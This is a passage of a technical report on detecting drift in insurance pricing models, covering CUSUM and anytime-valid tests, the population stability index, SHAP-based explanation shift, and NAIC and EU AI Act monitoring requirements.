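A yearly test can leave wrong prices in use for many months, so an insurer may want to check more often. But repeating an ordinary test makes false alarms more likely. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year without drift. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that daily checks would almost certainly produce false alarms within a year. In *Who Drifted* (2026), which studied systems that evaluate language models, a standard test on a moving window of data raised false alarms in 75% of the drift-free runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

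One solution is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart, a method from factory quality control. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, adapt it to models that predict the probability of an event. The user first chooses an error worth detecting, such as a doubling of the odds. For each group of new outcomes, the chart updates a score S:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + W)

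W is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the outcomes if the chosen error is present divided by their probability if the model is right. Suppose the model gives a driver a 5% chance of a claim, and the chosen error is that the true odds are double, which would make the chance 9.5%. A claim then adds log(9.5 / 5) = 0.64 to the score, and a year without a claim subtracts 0.05. The score tends to fall if the model is right and rise if the odds have doubled. It cannot go below zero, so a long period in which the model was right does not delay a later alarm.

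Franck and colleagues set the chart's alarm limit by simulating outcomes from the model's own predictions. In their tests, each time point had between one and about four outcomes, and they allowed a false alarm rate of 1 in 200 at each time point. With correct predictions, the first false alarm came after 205 to 234 time points on average. When they doubled or halved the odds, or made the predictions too extreme or not extreme enough, the chart took 14 to 43 time points on average to raise an alarm.

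They also tried the chart on a program that distinguishes vehicles from animals in photographs. Its training data contained no birds or planes. These began to appear at the 3,501st image, and the chart raised an alarm at the 3,533rd. Only two of four versions of the chart detected the change, because the others tested for errors in the opposite direction.

Insurers can expect much longer delays, since claims are rare and the changes they care about are smaller than a doubling. By the same ratio, a policy-year at a claim frequency of 5% provides, on average, about one-seventieth as much evidence of a 10% rise as of a doubling. To make the new rate 20 times as likely as the old one, an insurer would need about 170 policy-years for a doubling and about 12,400 for a 10% rise. The French test portfolio has a higher frequency and would need about 8,400 policy-years for a 10% rise, or just under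 three months if its 36,000 policy-years were spread evenly over one year. This is a best case, in which the monitor is set to detect exactly the right change from the day it starts and every claim is reported at once.

### Limiting false alarms over a model's lifetime

A CUSUM chart eventually raises a false alarm, whereas anytime-valid methods limit the chance of ever raising one. They work like a bet against the model. The insurer starts with an imaginary £1 and, in the example with a 5% prediction, multiplies it by 1.905 after a claim and by 0.952 after a year without one. If the model is right, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 1.905 + 0.95 × 0.952 = 1, so the bet makes no profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the stake ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20. The insurer can therefore check the stake every day and raise an alarm at £20, with at most a 5% risk of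 a false alarm over the model's whole life.

The drawback is that the stake shrinks while the model is right. After 1,000 policies it would typically be worth less than a millionth of a pound, and it would have to recover before the test could raise an alarm about a new change. Farran avoids this by dividing the stake among many bets that start on different dates. The later a bet starts, the smaller its share and the more it has to grow, so changes after a long stable period can still be slow to detect. His method also looks for any change in how outcomes compare with predictions, so it can raise an alarm when a model's calibration improves.

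Farran compared his method with others on artificial data. Each of the 10,000 runs had 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after. ADWIN is an established method that compares older and newer data within a window of varying length.

| | Farran's method | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a false alarm | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Average delay, sudden change everywhere | 77 | 27 |
| Average delay, gradual change everywhere | 189 | 27 |
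| Average delay, change spreading from a small region | 1,919 | 115 |

ADWIN was faster and had fewer false alarms, but it offers no guarantee for longer periods. Some other methods performed far worse at their default settings, and one raised a false alarm in 99.6% of runs. The last row matters most for insurers, because a change such as the rise in older drivers' risk affects only part of a portfolio. These observations were also much more informative than claims, because the model explained 96% of the variation in the outcome, whereas most motor policies have no claims.

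The guarantee assumes that each outcome is known before the next bet. An insurer that sells an annual policy in January will sell policies for eleven more months before it has the full result. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that simply multiplying the results is generally invalid when outcomes arrive several periods late, and that correcting for this makes the test less able to detect errors. An insurer could shorten the wait by treating each month of cover as a separate prediction, but late claims would remain a problem.

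The bet in the example also assumes that claims are independent, but in an icy week many drivers crash at once. Each additional claim doubles the stake, so ten additional claims would multiply it by about 1,000 and set off an alarm, even if the yearly risk had not changed. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) found that anytime-valid detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs on real forecast streams, at every threshold tested. It recommends counting the alarms on data without drift before relying on the guarantee.

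*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a credit risk monitor that can separate level from ranking in monthly checks. It takes the number of defaults in a month as given and tests whether they fall on the loans that the model rated as risky, so a general rise in defaults cannot trigger it. In the two-group motor portfolio, young drivers should have a third of the claims, however many there are. If their share settles at 29%, multiplying all prices by the same factor will not fully correct them. The expected share comes from the policies in force that month, so a change of mix does not distort this check, although it does distort the Gini score.

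After an alarm, the insurer still has to decide what to do. Franck and colleagues advise against simply recalibrating the model and continuing to use it, because the cause may be a new version of the model or a new kind of case. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, the automatic response to the alarms caused harm. The benefit came from a separate method of updating the forecasts that did not depend on the alarms.

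## Monitoring a model's explanations before claims are known

On the day it sells a policy, an insurer has the customer's rating factors, the model's prediction and, if it calculates them, the SHAP values that divide the prediction among the factors. It can compare these with earlier policies immediately, while the tests in the previous section need a year of claims. The comparison can show that the customers have changed, and sometimes whether the change affects their prices, but not that the same customers have become riskier.

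### The population stability index

Banks have a similar problem with loans. A bank that predicts a 5% default rate over 12 months has to wait 12 months to check it. Meanwhile, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain, banks compare current applicants with those in the training data. The usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI:

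PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × log(new share / old share)

The sum runs over the groups of one factor, such as age bands. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. This is the calculation for the two-group portfolio when more young drivers sign up:

| | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
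|---|---|---|---|
| Young drivers | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × log(2) = 0.14 |
| Older drivers | 80% | 60% | −0.20 × log(0.75) = 0.06 |
| Total | | | 0.20 |

The PSI is 0.20 regardless of the model. If the model has the right claim frequency for young drivers, 10 claims per 100 insured years, the shift toward them does no harm. If it learned a frequency of 7 from too few young drivers, the portfolio's predicted claims go from 10% too low to 17% too low.

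The population stability index (PSI) can also flag a change in a factor that the model doesn't use. If the share of customers who come from price comparison websites rises from 30% to 60%, the PSI for sales channel is 0.38, a "substantial" change. But a model that doesn't use sales channel still gives every customer the same prediction as before.

The fixed thresholds are also unreliable because the PSI's chance variation depends on the number of customers and groups. With 100 applications in ten equal groups, chance alone puts the index above 0.1 more than a third of the time. With very large samples, a significance test can flag changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that the share is stable, with a p-value of 0.15%, but the PSI is only 0.0001 and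 few people would call the factor unstable.

Very small groups can distort the index too. If a group is empty in one period but not the other, the PSI is infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one small group can dominate the total, and points to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that never exceeds log 2 (0.69). In the paper's own example, a share rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, which adds less than 0.01 to the PSI. But a rise from 0.01% to 2% adds 0.11, enough to cross the lower threshold.

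An insurer could apply the PSI to the predictions instead, which would remove the false alarm about sales channel. However, changes in the insurer's customers can offset each other. If drivers become younger but their cars become less powerful, the distribution of predictions may stay the same.

### A classifier that tells old customers from new ones

Checking one factor at a time also misses changes in how factors combine. In the earlier example with SHAP values, the four combinations of driver age and car power each made up a quarter of the portfolio. Suppose young drivers with powerful cars and older drivers with low-powered cars each grow to 40%, while the other two combinations shrink to 10% each. Half of the drivers are still young and half of the cars are still powerful, so the PSI is zero for both factors, but the average prediction rises from 10 to 10.6 claims per 100 years.

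A domain classifier can detect a change in the distribution of rating factors. The analyst labels each old policy 0 and each new policy 1, trains a classifier to predict the label from the rating factors, and calculates its AUC on policies held out of training. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish the two periods. In the PSI example, where the share of young drivers doubles, the best possible AUC is 0.6. Ji and colleagues used such a classifier to find which health records had changed in 2020.

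The classifier has to be flexible enough to find combinations, but this flexibility can also cause false alarms. For example, each year's portfolio contains cars registered more recently than any in the year before. A classifier given the registration year can use it to recognise many new policies, even if the average age of the cars is unchanged and the pricing model uses age rather than registration year.

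### Explanation shift

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed giving the classifier SHAP values instead of rating factors. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the prediction model on old data and set some old data aside.
2. Calculate the SHAP values of every prediction for the old data set aside and for the new data.
3. Train a second model, usually a logistic regression, to tell old rows of SHAP values from new ones.
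4. Calculate this second model's AUC on rows it was not trained on, and read its coefficients.

The AUC indicates the size of the change, and the coefficients indicate which factors it involves. A factor that never affects the prediction has a SHAP value of zero for everyone, so a change in it cannot cause an alarm. A driver's SHAP values add up to the difference between that driver's prediction and the average prediction, so two drivers with different predictions must have different SHAP values. But drivers with the same prediction can also have different SHAP values, so SHAP values can reveal offsetting changes that leave the distribution of predictions the same.

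In a GLM, as noted earlier, a factor's SHAP value on the logarithmic scale is its coefficient times its distance from the average, here the average in the old data. Suppose a GLM has these two factors:

| | Coefficient | Old average | New average | Change in average SHAP value | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car age in years | 0.001 | 8 | 14 | 0.006 | +0.6% |
| Bonus-malus score | 0.02 | 60 | 65 | 0.10 | +10.5% |

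If car ages typically vary by 4 years and scores by 15 points, the change in car age is 1.5 times its usual spread and the change in score is only a third of its usual spread. A monitor of the inputs would therefore rank car age first. In SHAP values, however, the change for score is almost 17 times as large as the change for car age.

But the AUC does not automatically reflect this difference. It depends on how well the classifier can separate old values from new ones, and multiplying every car age by 0.001 doesn't make them harder to separate. An ordinary logistic regression can compensate with a coefficient 1,000 times as large. Mougan and colleagues used a software package's default settings, which penalise large coefficients. This penalty reduces the influence of unimportant factors, but the effect weakens as the data grow. Only a coefficient of exactly zero is sure to remove a factor.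 An insurer should therefore also look at how far the average SHAP values have moved, because that shows the effect on prices.

### What the experiments found

Mougan and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data. They trained a model on an outcome that was the product of two independent inputs, plus noise. They then drew new data in which each input kept its distribution but the two had a correlation of 0.2. With 50,000 cases in each set, tests of the separate inputs detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while tests of the SHAP values did (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁷). When they shifted an input unrelated to the outcome, the test of that input detected the shift, but the tests of the predictions and SHAP values did not.

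Mougan Navarro's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), compares the method with others in more detail. In one experiment, he gradually increased the correlation between two inputs. In another, he trained a model to predict income for one ethnic group in American census data, then gradually added people from a group it had not been trained on. The table shows the correlation between each monitor's reading and the size of the change, where 1 is perfect. The last column is for a tree-based income model.

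| Monitor | Changing correlation | New group |
|---|---|---|
| Test of separate inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on SHAP values | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In the first column, the SHAP values probably did better than the inputs in large part because both classifiers were logistic regressions, which add up the effects of separate inputs and so cannot detect a change that affects only the correlation between inputs. A tree-based classifier on the inputs might have detected it. In the second column, the simplest test did as well as the SHAP values. Monitoring the predictions worked almost as well in both experiments, so the main benefit of SHAP values is that they help locate a change.

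The location is not always stable, however. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on Californians in 2014 to predict whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes, and monitored it on people from other states in 2018. Puerto Rico differed most, mainly in citizenship. In the thesis, which describes the same task and set-up, Kansas differed most, with place of birth among the main factors. In both accounts, California in 2018 had changed least.

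The AUC's absolute value is also hard to interpret. In one test where half of the new cases came from an unfamiliar group, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.625 depending on the types of model and classifier. An insurer can compare readings from the same set-up over time, but it cannot adopt another company's threshold. The experiments also do not establish that a higher AUC means a less accurate model, and Mougan Navarro says the method cannot predict a loss of accuracy.

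### Why a change in risk alone is invisible

In the two-group portfolio, suppose again that older drivers' claim frequency rises from 5 to 6.25 while the mix of customers stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of young drivers | 20% | 20% |
| Prediction for young and older drivers | 10 and 5 | 10 and 5 |
| SHAP value of age for young and older drivers | 0.55 and −0.14 | 0.55 and −0.14 |
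| Actual claims per 100 years | 6 | 7 |

Predictions and SHAP values are calculated from the same fixed formula and the same rating factors. If the distribution of the factors doesn't change, nothing calculated from them with that formula can change, except by chance. All the monitors described so far would have missed the French age drift that Brauer and colleagues simulated, because the simulation changed the claims but not the policyholders.

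No algorithm can detect pure concept drift better than chance without claims, because the data it receives are the same whether or not the risk has changed. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 5% of normal years will also raise an alarm in 5% of years with pure concept drift. Collecting more applications doesn't help. As *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, more data without outcomes describe the inputs more precisely but cannot show which of the possible relations between inputs and outcome is the true one.

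Mougan Navarro accepts this limit, but he shows that SHAP values differ between two models fitted to the same inputs and different outcomes. SHAP values can therefore help explain concept drift after the claims arrive and the insurer has refitted its model.

Even a large change in risk can leave hardly any trace in a model's inputs. The 2020 lockdowns were one of the largest changes in risk that most British motor insurers had ever faced, yet they left hardly any trace in those insurers' rating factors. Such pure concept drift may be rare, because whatever changes the risk usually leaves some trace in the inputs. When more applicants for life insurance conceal that they smoke, for example, the number of declared smokers falls. To detect changes that don't show up in the existing inputs, the insurer can add inputs that are closer to the cause, such as recorded mileage, or obtain some outcomes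 early, as life insurers do with random holdouts.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods also estimate how accurate a model is on new data, rather than only detecting a change. Most use the model's own confidence. Suppose a model estimates a calibrated probability that each claim is fraudulent, and the insurer treats any claim above 50% as fraud. If the model gives one claim 90% and another 40%, the chance of a correct decision is 90% for the first and 60% for the second, so the expected accuracy on the two is 75%.

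Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on new cases. If the model is right in 80% of old cases, they find the confidence level that 80% of those cases exceed. If 72% of new cases exceed that level, they estimate that its accuracy on new cases is 72%. On image and text data, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

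They also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Knowing an arbitrary model's accuracy on new data requires assumptions that determine P(Y | X) there, because without them the same data are compatible with different accuracies.

In an invented example, 20% of the claims in an insurer's old data are fraudulent. Customers reported 80% of the fraudulent claims late, but only 20% of the honest ones. The insurer's fraud model classifies every late claim as fraudulent and every other claim as honest, which is correct for 80% of the old claims. The share of late claims then rises from 32% to 44%.

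| Assumption | Share of fraudulent claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A late claim is as likely to be fraudulent as before | 25% | 75% |
| A fraudulent claim is as likely to be late as before, and so is an honest one | 40% | 80% |

The first assumption is covariate shift and the second is a strict form of label shift. The insurer cannot tell which assumption holds by looking at the new claims, because both predict the same 44%. It has to investigate some of the claims or know why the share has changed.

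Recent methods improve the estimates but still require an assumption. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, assume covariate shift and estimate accuracy and similar measures for yes/no predictions on tabular data. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that averaging a model's confidence often beat more complex estimators on artificial data with covariate shift, but the ranking depended heavily on the case. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the outcome and the inputs to shift together, provided that only a few inputs do. This assumption is weaker, but the insurer still has to accept it without seeing outcomes.

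Confidence-based estimates are nearly circular for a claim-frequency model. They use the sum of the model's predictions as the expected number of claims, so the estimated shortfall is always zero, even after older drivers' risk rises. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on safety classifiers, makes the general point that such estimates are valid while the model is calibrated, "not through drift".

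Before claims are known, an insurer can still use its model's predictions to calculate how a change in the mix of policies alone should affect its Gini score. For example, if the share of young drivers doubles and each group's risk stays the same, the score should rise from 0.14 to 0.18. If the score calculated from claims is later 0.14, the insurer will know that something other than the mix has changed. An insurer that doesn't trust its predictions can reweight old policies and their claims instead, as in the earlier example with electric cars. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) develops this approach for measures of error such as the deviance, again assuming that P(Y | X) is unchanged.

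### Correlated factors and the choice of reference data

Because SHAP values also depend on the reference portfolio, the choice of reference can hide a change or create one. In the GLM example, the average bonus-malus score rises from 60 to 65. The new drivers' SHAP values for the score have a mean of 0.10 when measured from the old average. If the software measures them from the new average, their mean is zero, which hides the rise. The insurer therefore needs to keep the old reference data.

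Correlated factors complicate this. Observational SHAP values use the correlations among factors to fill in the unknown ones. For two factors with coefficients a and b, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the first factor's value is:

SHAP value of x1 = a × x1 + (r / 2) × (b × x1 − a × x2)

Here r is the correlation in the reference data. Mougan Navarro uses a linear example of this kind to argue that SHAP values can detect a change in correlation, but he has to calculate the new values with the new correlation. If r stays at its old value of zero, the SHAP value of x1 is a × x1, and its distribution does not change. If the insurer updates r, the method raises an alarm even though every driver gets the same prediction as before.

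Interventional SHAP values with a fixed reference are easier to interpret because the same driver always gets the same values. Calculating them involves running the model on combinations of features that no real driver could have, but for a given driver these combinations are the same in both periods.

Correlation can also mislead at the last step, because the logistic regression can assign a change to either of two SHAP values that move together. An actuary should therefore treat its largest coefficient as a starting point for investigation.

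### Too many alarms

An insurer that tests each of 50 rating factors at the 5% level every month can expect two or three false alarms a month, and may also get correct alarms about harmless changes. In *McUDI*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024) measured how often such alarms occur with models that predict failures of hard disks and of computing jobs. They counted a batch of data as drifted if the model's error rate had changed significantly, and as stable otherwise. The standard test on all inputs wrongly flagged 91% of the stable disk batches and all of the stable job batches.

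They then limited the test to the inputs that mattered most to the model. For disks, this left about 7 of 19 inputs. The share of stable batches recognised rose to 44%, while the share of drifted batches detected fell slightly, from 72% to 69%. For jobs, it left about 9 of 15 inputs, and the test still recognised only 1% of stable batches. Ignoring unimportant inputs helps when they cause most of the alarms, but an important input can also change without making the model less accurate.

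A monitor that tracks only the ranking of important factors can miss a fall in performance. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added random noise to the inputs of several models and found that the ranking of factors by SHAP value could stay the same while performance fell. They call their changes covariate drift, but noise in a recorded age also weakens the relation between that age and the outcome, so P(Y | X) changes too. Their result is stronger evidence against monitoring rankings than against comparing whole distributions of SHAP values. In Mougan Navarro's experiment with changing correlation, a monitor based on rankings scored 0.52, compared with 0.99 for the classifier on SHAP values.

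Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several monitors and auditing the model if any of them raises an alarm. This catches more changes but, as with the yearly tests, also raises more false alarms. An insurer could instead review most alarms weekly and treat an alarm as urgent only if the change would move the average prediction by, say, 2% or more.

### Whether explanations change before a model fails

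An alarm is most useful if it comes before the losses, but most studies of SHAP monitoring don't test whether it does. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) tested this for models that classify networks, such as accounts linked by payments. Each model gave a set of possible answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. The study recorded when this guarantee failed and when the importance of the links in the network began to change.

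In four kinds of gradual change, their monitors gave warning a median of 8 to 14.5 time steps before the guarantee failed. They gave no advance warning when the change was sudden. The early warnings depended on the models having two clues to the same answer. As one clue disappeared, its importance fell, but the other kept the predictions accurate for a while. A motor model might similarly identify high-mileage drivers from either their declared mileage or their commuting. If more customers left the mileage question blank, the SHAP values for mileage would change before the predictions became much worse.

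Users can check for such a backup in advance by removing one clue from the old data and measuring the remaining accuracy. Of 30 models, 18 kept an accuracy of at least 96%. When that clue later disappeared, the median alarm came 29 steps early for these 18 models and 3.5 steps late for the other 12.

The monitor of total importance also missed one harmful change in the inputs in all 30 runs. A second monitor, which tracks how importance is divided among types of link, detected it. When Szandala and Raczkowski set every monitor to avoid false alarms on harmless changes, monitors that use only the network's structure gave warnings at least as early, but they could not show whether the model relied on what had changed. None of the monitors that don't use outcomes gave advance warning when a real market shut down abruptly.

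## What insurance supervisors require after deployment

Whether an insurer is required to monitor its models depends on where it operates and what decisions it uses them for. In the United States, each state supervises the insurers that do business there. The state commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts laws and guidance but cannot impose them on a state.

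The NAIC's 2023 Model Bulletin is the commissioners' main guidance on AI. It describes how they expect insurers to govern, document and test their AI systems and oversee suppliers. It clarifies that existing insurance law also covers decisions made with AI, and adds no new law. About 24 states had adopted the bulletin by spring 2026, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) has been developing a questionnaire, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, for examiners to check how insurers control their models in practice. Version 5.0, from August 2026, has four exhibits.

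| Exhibit | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models in each part of the business, with GLMs, generative or agentic AI, and other models counted separately |
| B | Its programme for governing AI, including how it decides whether a system should stay in use |
| C | Details of each high-risk model, including its limitations, testing and monitoring |
| D | The sources of the models' data, such as driving behaviour, medical records or weather |

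Agentic AI means systems that carry out several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The insurer sets its own criteria for what counts as high-risk. A regulator may stop after Exhibit A if the answers suggest that the insurer uses little AI or that the risks are low.

Regulators can choose whether to use the exhibits, and the NAIC states that its questions create no new requirements for an insurer's AI programme. But regulators are supposed to cite their examination powers, or another legal authority, when they send the questions, and an insurer under examination can't decline to answer. It may therefore have to describe its monitoring to an examiner even though the Supplement doesn't require it to monitor in any particular way.

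### The twelve-state pilot

Twelve states tested the questionnaire between March and September 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some included it in examinations already planned, while others sent it separately (NAIC minutes, 2026). Each state could change the questions or add its own. Materials for a July meeting of the NAIC (2026) show that some states had not yet sent any questions because they were waiting for their examinations to start.

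The pilot mainly tested whether insurers and examiners understood the questions. The NAIC staff's summary of changes to the *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* lists clearer definitions, a better distinction between AI systems and AI models, and an explicit request for a list of the insurer's models. Reporting on the pilot in August, Wisconsin's commissioner, Nathan Houdek, described how the states were using the questionnaire but gave no findings about any insurer's models.

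It is therefore unclear whether an examiner using this questionnaire would recognise a model that has gone out of date. The NAIC could test this by giving examiners completed questionnaires for several models, some known to have degraded, and counting how many of the degraded ones they identify.

The NAIC published version 6.0 of its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement in October and received more than 20 comment letters, many from insurers' trade associations. Version 7.0 followed within weeks. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), the working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's national meeting on 14–17 November.

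Version 7.0 is narrower in several respects. For example, Exhibit D now covers only the data behind high-risk models. But examiners also request supporting documents, so they don't have to rely only on an insurer's description of its own controls.

The new version also has more guidance on human review. Examiners consider whether reviewers have the authority and experience to overrule the system, and how often they do so. Human review is useful when a single decision is visibly wrong, such as a refusal to pay a valid claim, but much less useful against drift. When older drivers' risk rises in the two-group portfolio, a person who reviews their quotes one at a time cannot notice the change, because each quote looks the same as it did the year before.

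### What an examiner learns about drift

The NAIC's definition of model drift, much like Wisconsin's, covers changes in the definitions, distributions and statistical properties of the data. Including "definitions" is sensible because it covers cases like the new formula for kidney function. But the NAIC's definition does not separate covariate shift from concept drift, and an insurer needs different data to detect each of them.

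In version 5.0, Exhibit C has an open question about testing. The insurer explains how it validated the model before deployment, how it tests for drift, accuracy and loss of performance, and how it monitors the model afterwards. The exhibit doesn't require a particular measure, threshold or interval between tests, so two very different answers could both look complete. For example, one motor insurer might write that it calculates the population stability index for every rating factor each month and that all values are below 0.1, while another might write that it compares predicted and actual claims by age group once a year.

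Although the first answer sounds more diligent, an insurer with that monitor could have given it throughout the 2020 lockdowns, because they hardly changed the rating factors. An examiner would also need to ask which changes each monitor can detect and how long detection would take.

Insurers also report the date of the last test in Exhibit C, which can make the evidence look more recent than it is. On the annual schedule that Brauer and colleagues describe, the form would show a 2025 date for a test of 2024 claims. In life insurance, the latest test may be a check of random holdouts, which compares risk classes and uses no data on deaths. The examiner should also ask what kind of outcomes the test used and which period they come from.

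These entries concern what the insurer did in the past or does after deployment. The entry on the model's limitations, which includes inputs outside the domain of the training data, is the clearest request for evidence of how the model would behave under changed conditions. An insurer with the tree ensemble from the earlier example could report there that the model treats a driver with a bonus-malus score of 130 like one with a score of 100, and that this probably makes the quote too low. It could also complete the entry by writing only that the model is not intended for scores above 100, but then the examiner would not learn what happens if a driver with a higher score applies.

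Exhibit B addresses distribution shift less directly. In it, insurers describe how they include AI in their Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, an internal review of whether they have enough capital in normal and stressed conditions. A motor insurer could use that review to calculate how a 20% rise in repair costs would affect a portfolio priced by its current model. But the assessment covers the solvency of the whole company, so a model could seriously underprice one group of customers without visibly changing the result.

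Legal 500 reports that version 7.0 simplified the question on testing and validation. It also added a question about which material changes lead the insurer to approve, revalidate or more closely monitor a model, which could produce better evidence. An insurer could answer with the record, recommended earlier, of expected failures and their first signs. For example, it could commit to reviewing its frequency model if car traffic changes by more than 10%, and an examiner could later check this against traffic counts. An insurer that lists only changes to the model itself, such as a new version or a new data supplier, has no plan for outside changes such as a lockdown.

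For models from outside suppliers, examiners may ask how the insurer gets enough evidence to monitor them and how it learns of important changes. A model's name and version are not enough, because its performance can change without retraining. In August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, gave the commissioners the example of a UK AI Security Institute test in which advanced models performed 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when allowed ten times as much computation. An insurer that resubmits the same old claim notes every week, as suggested earlier, would have some evidence of its own if a supplier changed something.

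### Leaving out GLMs and other fixed models

Version 5.0 states that GLMs, like other machine-learning models, need effective governance, including ongoing monitoring of their performance. The NAIC has since made it easier for regulators to exclude them. Version 6.0 let regulators leave GLMs out of Exhibits B to D. Version 7.0 lets them leave some or all GLMs out of the whole Supplement, along with other predictive models such as rule-based systems and fixed mathematical formulas. The stated reason is that rate filings already provide sufficient oversight of these models. Insurers had suggested basing the exclusion on whether a model is static and transparent rather than on whether it is called a GLM.

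An American insurer submits its prices to a state in a set of documents called a rate filing. The state can refer a property and casualty pricing model to a team of specialists at the NAIC, who require comprehensive documentation and have a checklist for GLMs, as the NAIC's *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?* explains. A reviewer who has a GLM's coefficients can find an implausible prediction, such as the $597,000 claim, before the insurer sells any policies. This is much harder with a large tree ensemble or neural network. If examiners have time for only a few models, they can reasonably choose the ones whose behaviour is harder to foresee.

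But a readable formula can still become outdated. The French GLM lost accuracy under simulated drift even though its coefficients stayed the same. A static model should be expected to behave predictably, but also to produce wrong prices when claims change.

Regulators do eventually see the outcomes, because insurers file again when they want new rates and support the request with recent losses. Supporters of the exclusion could cite this in its defence, and it is a fair point when costs rise. It is weaker when costs fall, because the insurer usually decides when to file and has little reason to hurry if its prices are too high. When British claims fell in 2020, for example, an outdated model would have erred in the insurer's favour. A new filing may also correct only the overall level of prices, leaving errors that cancel out in the total, such as those for the city and country drivers.

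Many of the models concerned never appear in a rate filing. Exhibit A also covers marketing, claims handling, fraud detection and reserves, all of which can involve GLMs. The argument applies even less to rule-based systems. An examiner can read every rule that a life insurer uses to waive medical exams, but couldn't tell from those rules or the insurer's rates that more applicants were hiding that they smoke.

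The regulator still makes the choice, and model type is only one factor to consider. A state regulator could therefore skip questions about how a GLM's formula works and still ask about the model's limits, latest test and monitoring. An insurer that already runs yearly tests could answer these questions in a page or two.

### Alarms that lead to action

Imsirovic also told the commissioners that when a predictive model drifts, he would expect the insurer to have responded, for example by adjusting a threshold, limiting the model's use or adding human review. According to the NAIC minutes, he considered a monitoring dashboard that never leads to any change weak evidence of control. He was speaking for discussion only, and his remarks are neither NAIC guidance nor part of AM Best's rating criteria.

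His test is a good one for a monitor that has raised alarms. It is harder to apply to one that has been silent, because how often a monitor should be silent depends on its threshold. Take the earlier example of the yearly ranking test, in which a small drift occurs in one year out of five. At a threshold of 0.05, the test raises a false alarm in 5% of years without drift and misses 75% of the drifts. The chance of no alarm in a given year is:

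0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91

If the years are independent, the chance of five years in a row with no alarm is 0.91⁵, or 62%. At the looser threshold of 0.32, the test raises no alarm in 68% of years without drift and misses 37% of drifts, so the chance of a year with no alarm is 0.62 and the chance of five in a row is 0.62⁵, or 9%. Five years with no alarm would be normal for the first insurer but a reason to inspect the second insurer's monitor. An examiner who doesn't know the threshold can't tell which case applies.

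An insurer can also directly test a monitor that has raised no alarms. It could artificially raise one group's claims in a copy of its data, as Brauer and colleagues did, and show the examiner whether the monitor detects the increase. This would provide evidence of how the monitor responds to changed conditions before any real change happens.

### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act sets binding duties for high-risk AI systems, including those that insurers use to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The Act does not list motor insurance as high-risk, so the French pricing model would fall outside these duties. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

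Article 72 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. An insurer that builds a pricing model for its own use is both the provider and the user. As the provider, it must actively collect and analyse data on the model's performance throughout the model's lifetime to check that the model still complies with the Act, and have a written plan for doing so.

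Article 72 imposes a stronger obligation than anything in the NAIC's Supplement, because the insurer has to monitor its model whether or not an examiner asks. But it doesn't specify a statistical test or a maximum acceptable error, and it can't shorten the wait for outcomes. A life insurer without random holdouts could comply for years and still learn little about its model, because few of the people it insures would have died.

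In addition to the monitoring after deployment covered by Article 72, Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. For a model like the one that predicted inpatient consultations, a change in what the insurer pays for would be such a circumstance. That insurer knew about its new rule in advance, so it could have warned the model's users before the model made any errors as a result. The Act does not require the provider to calculate how large the error would be.

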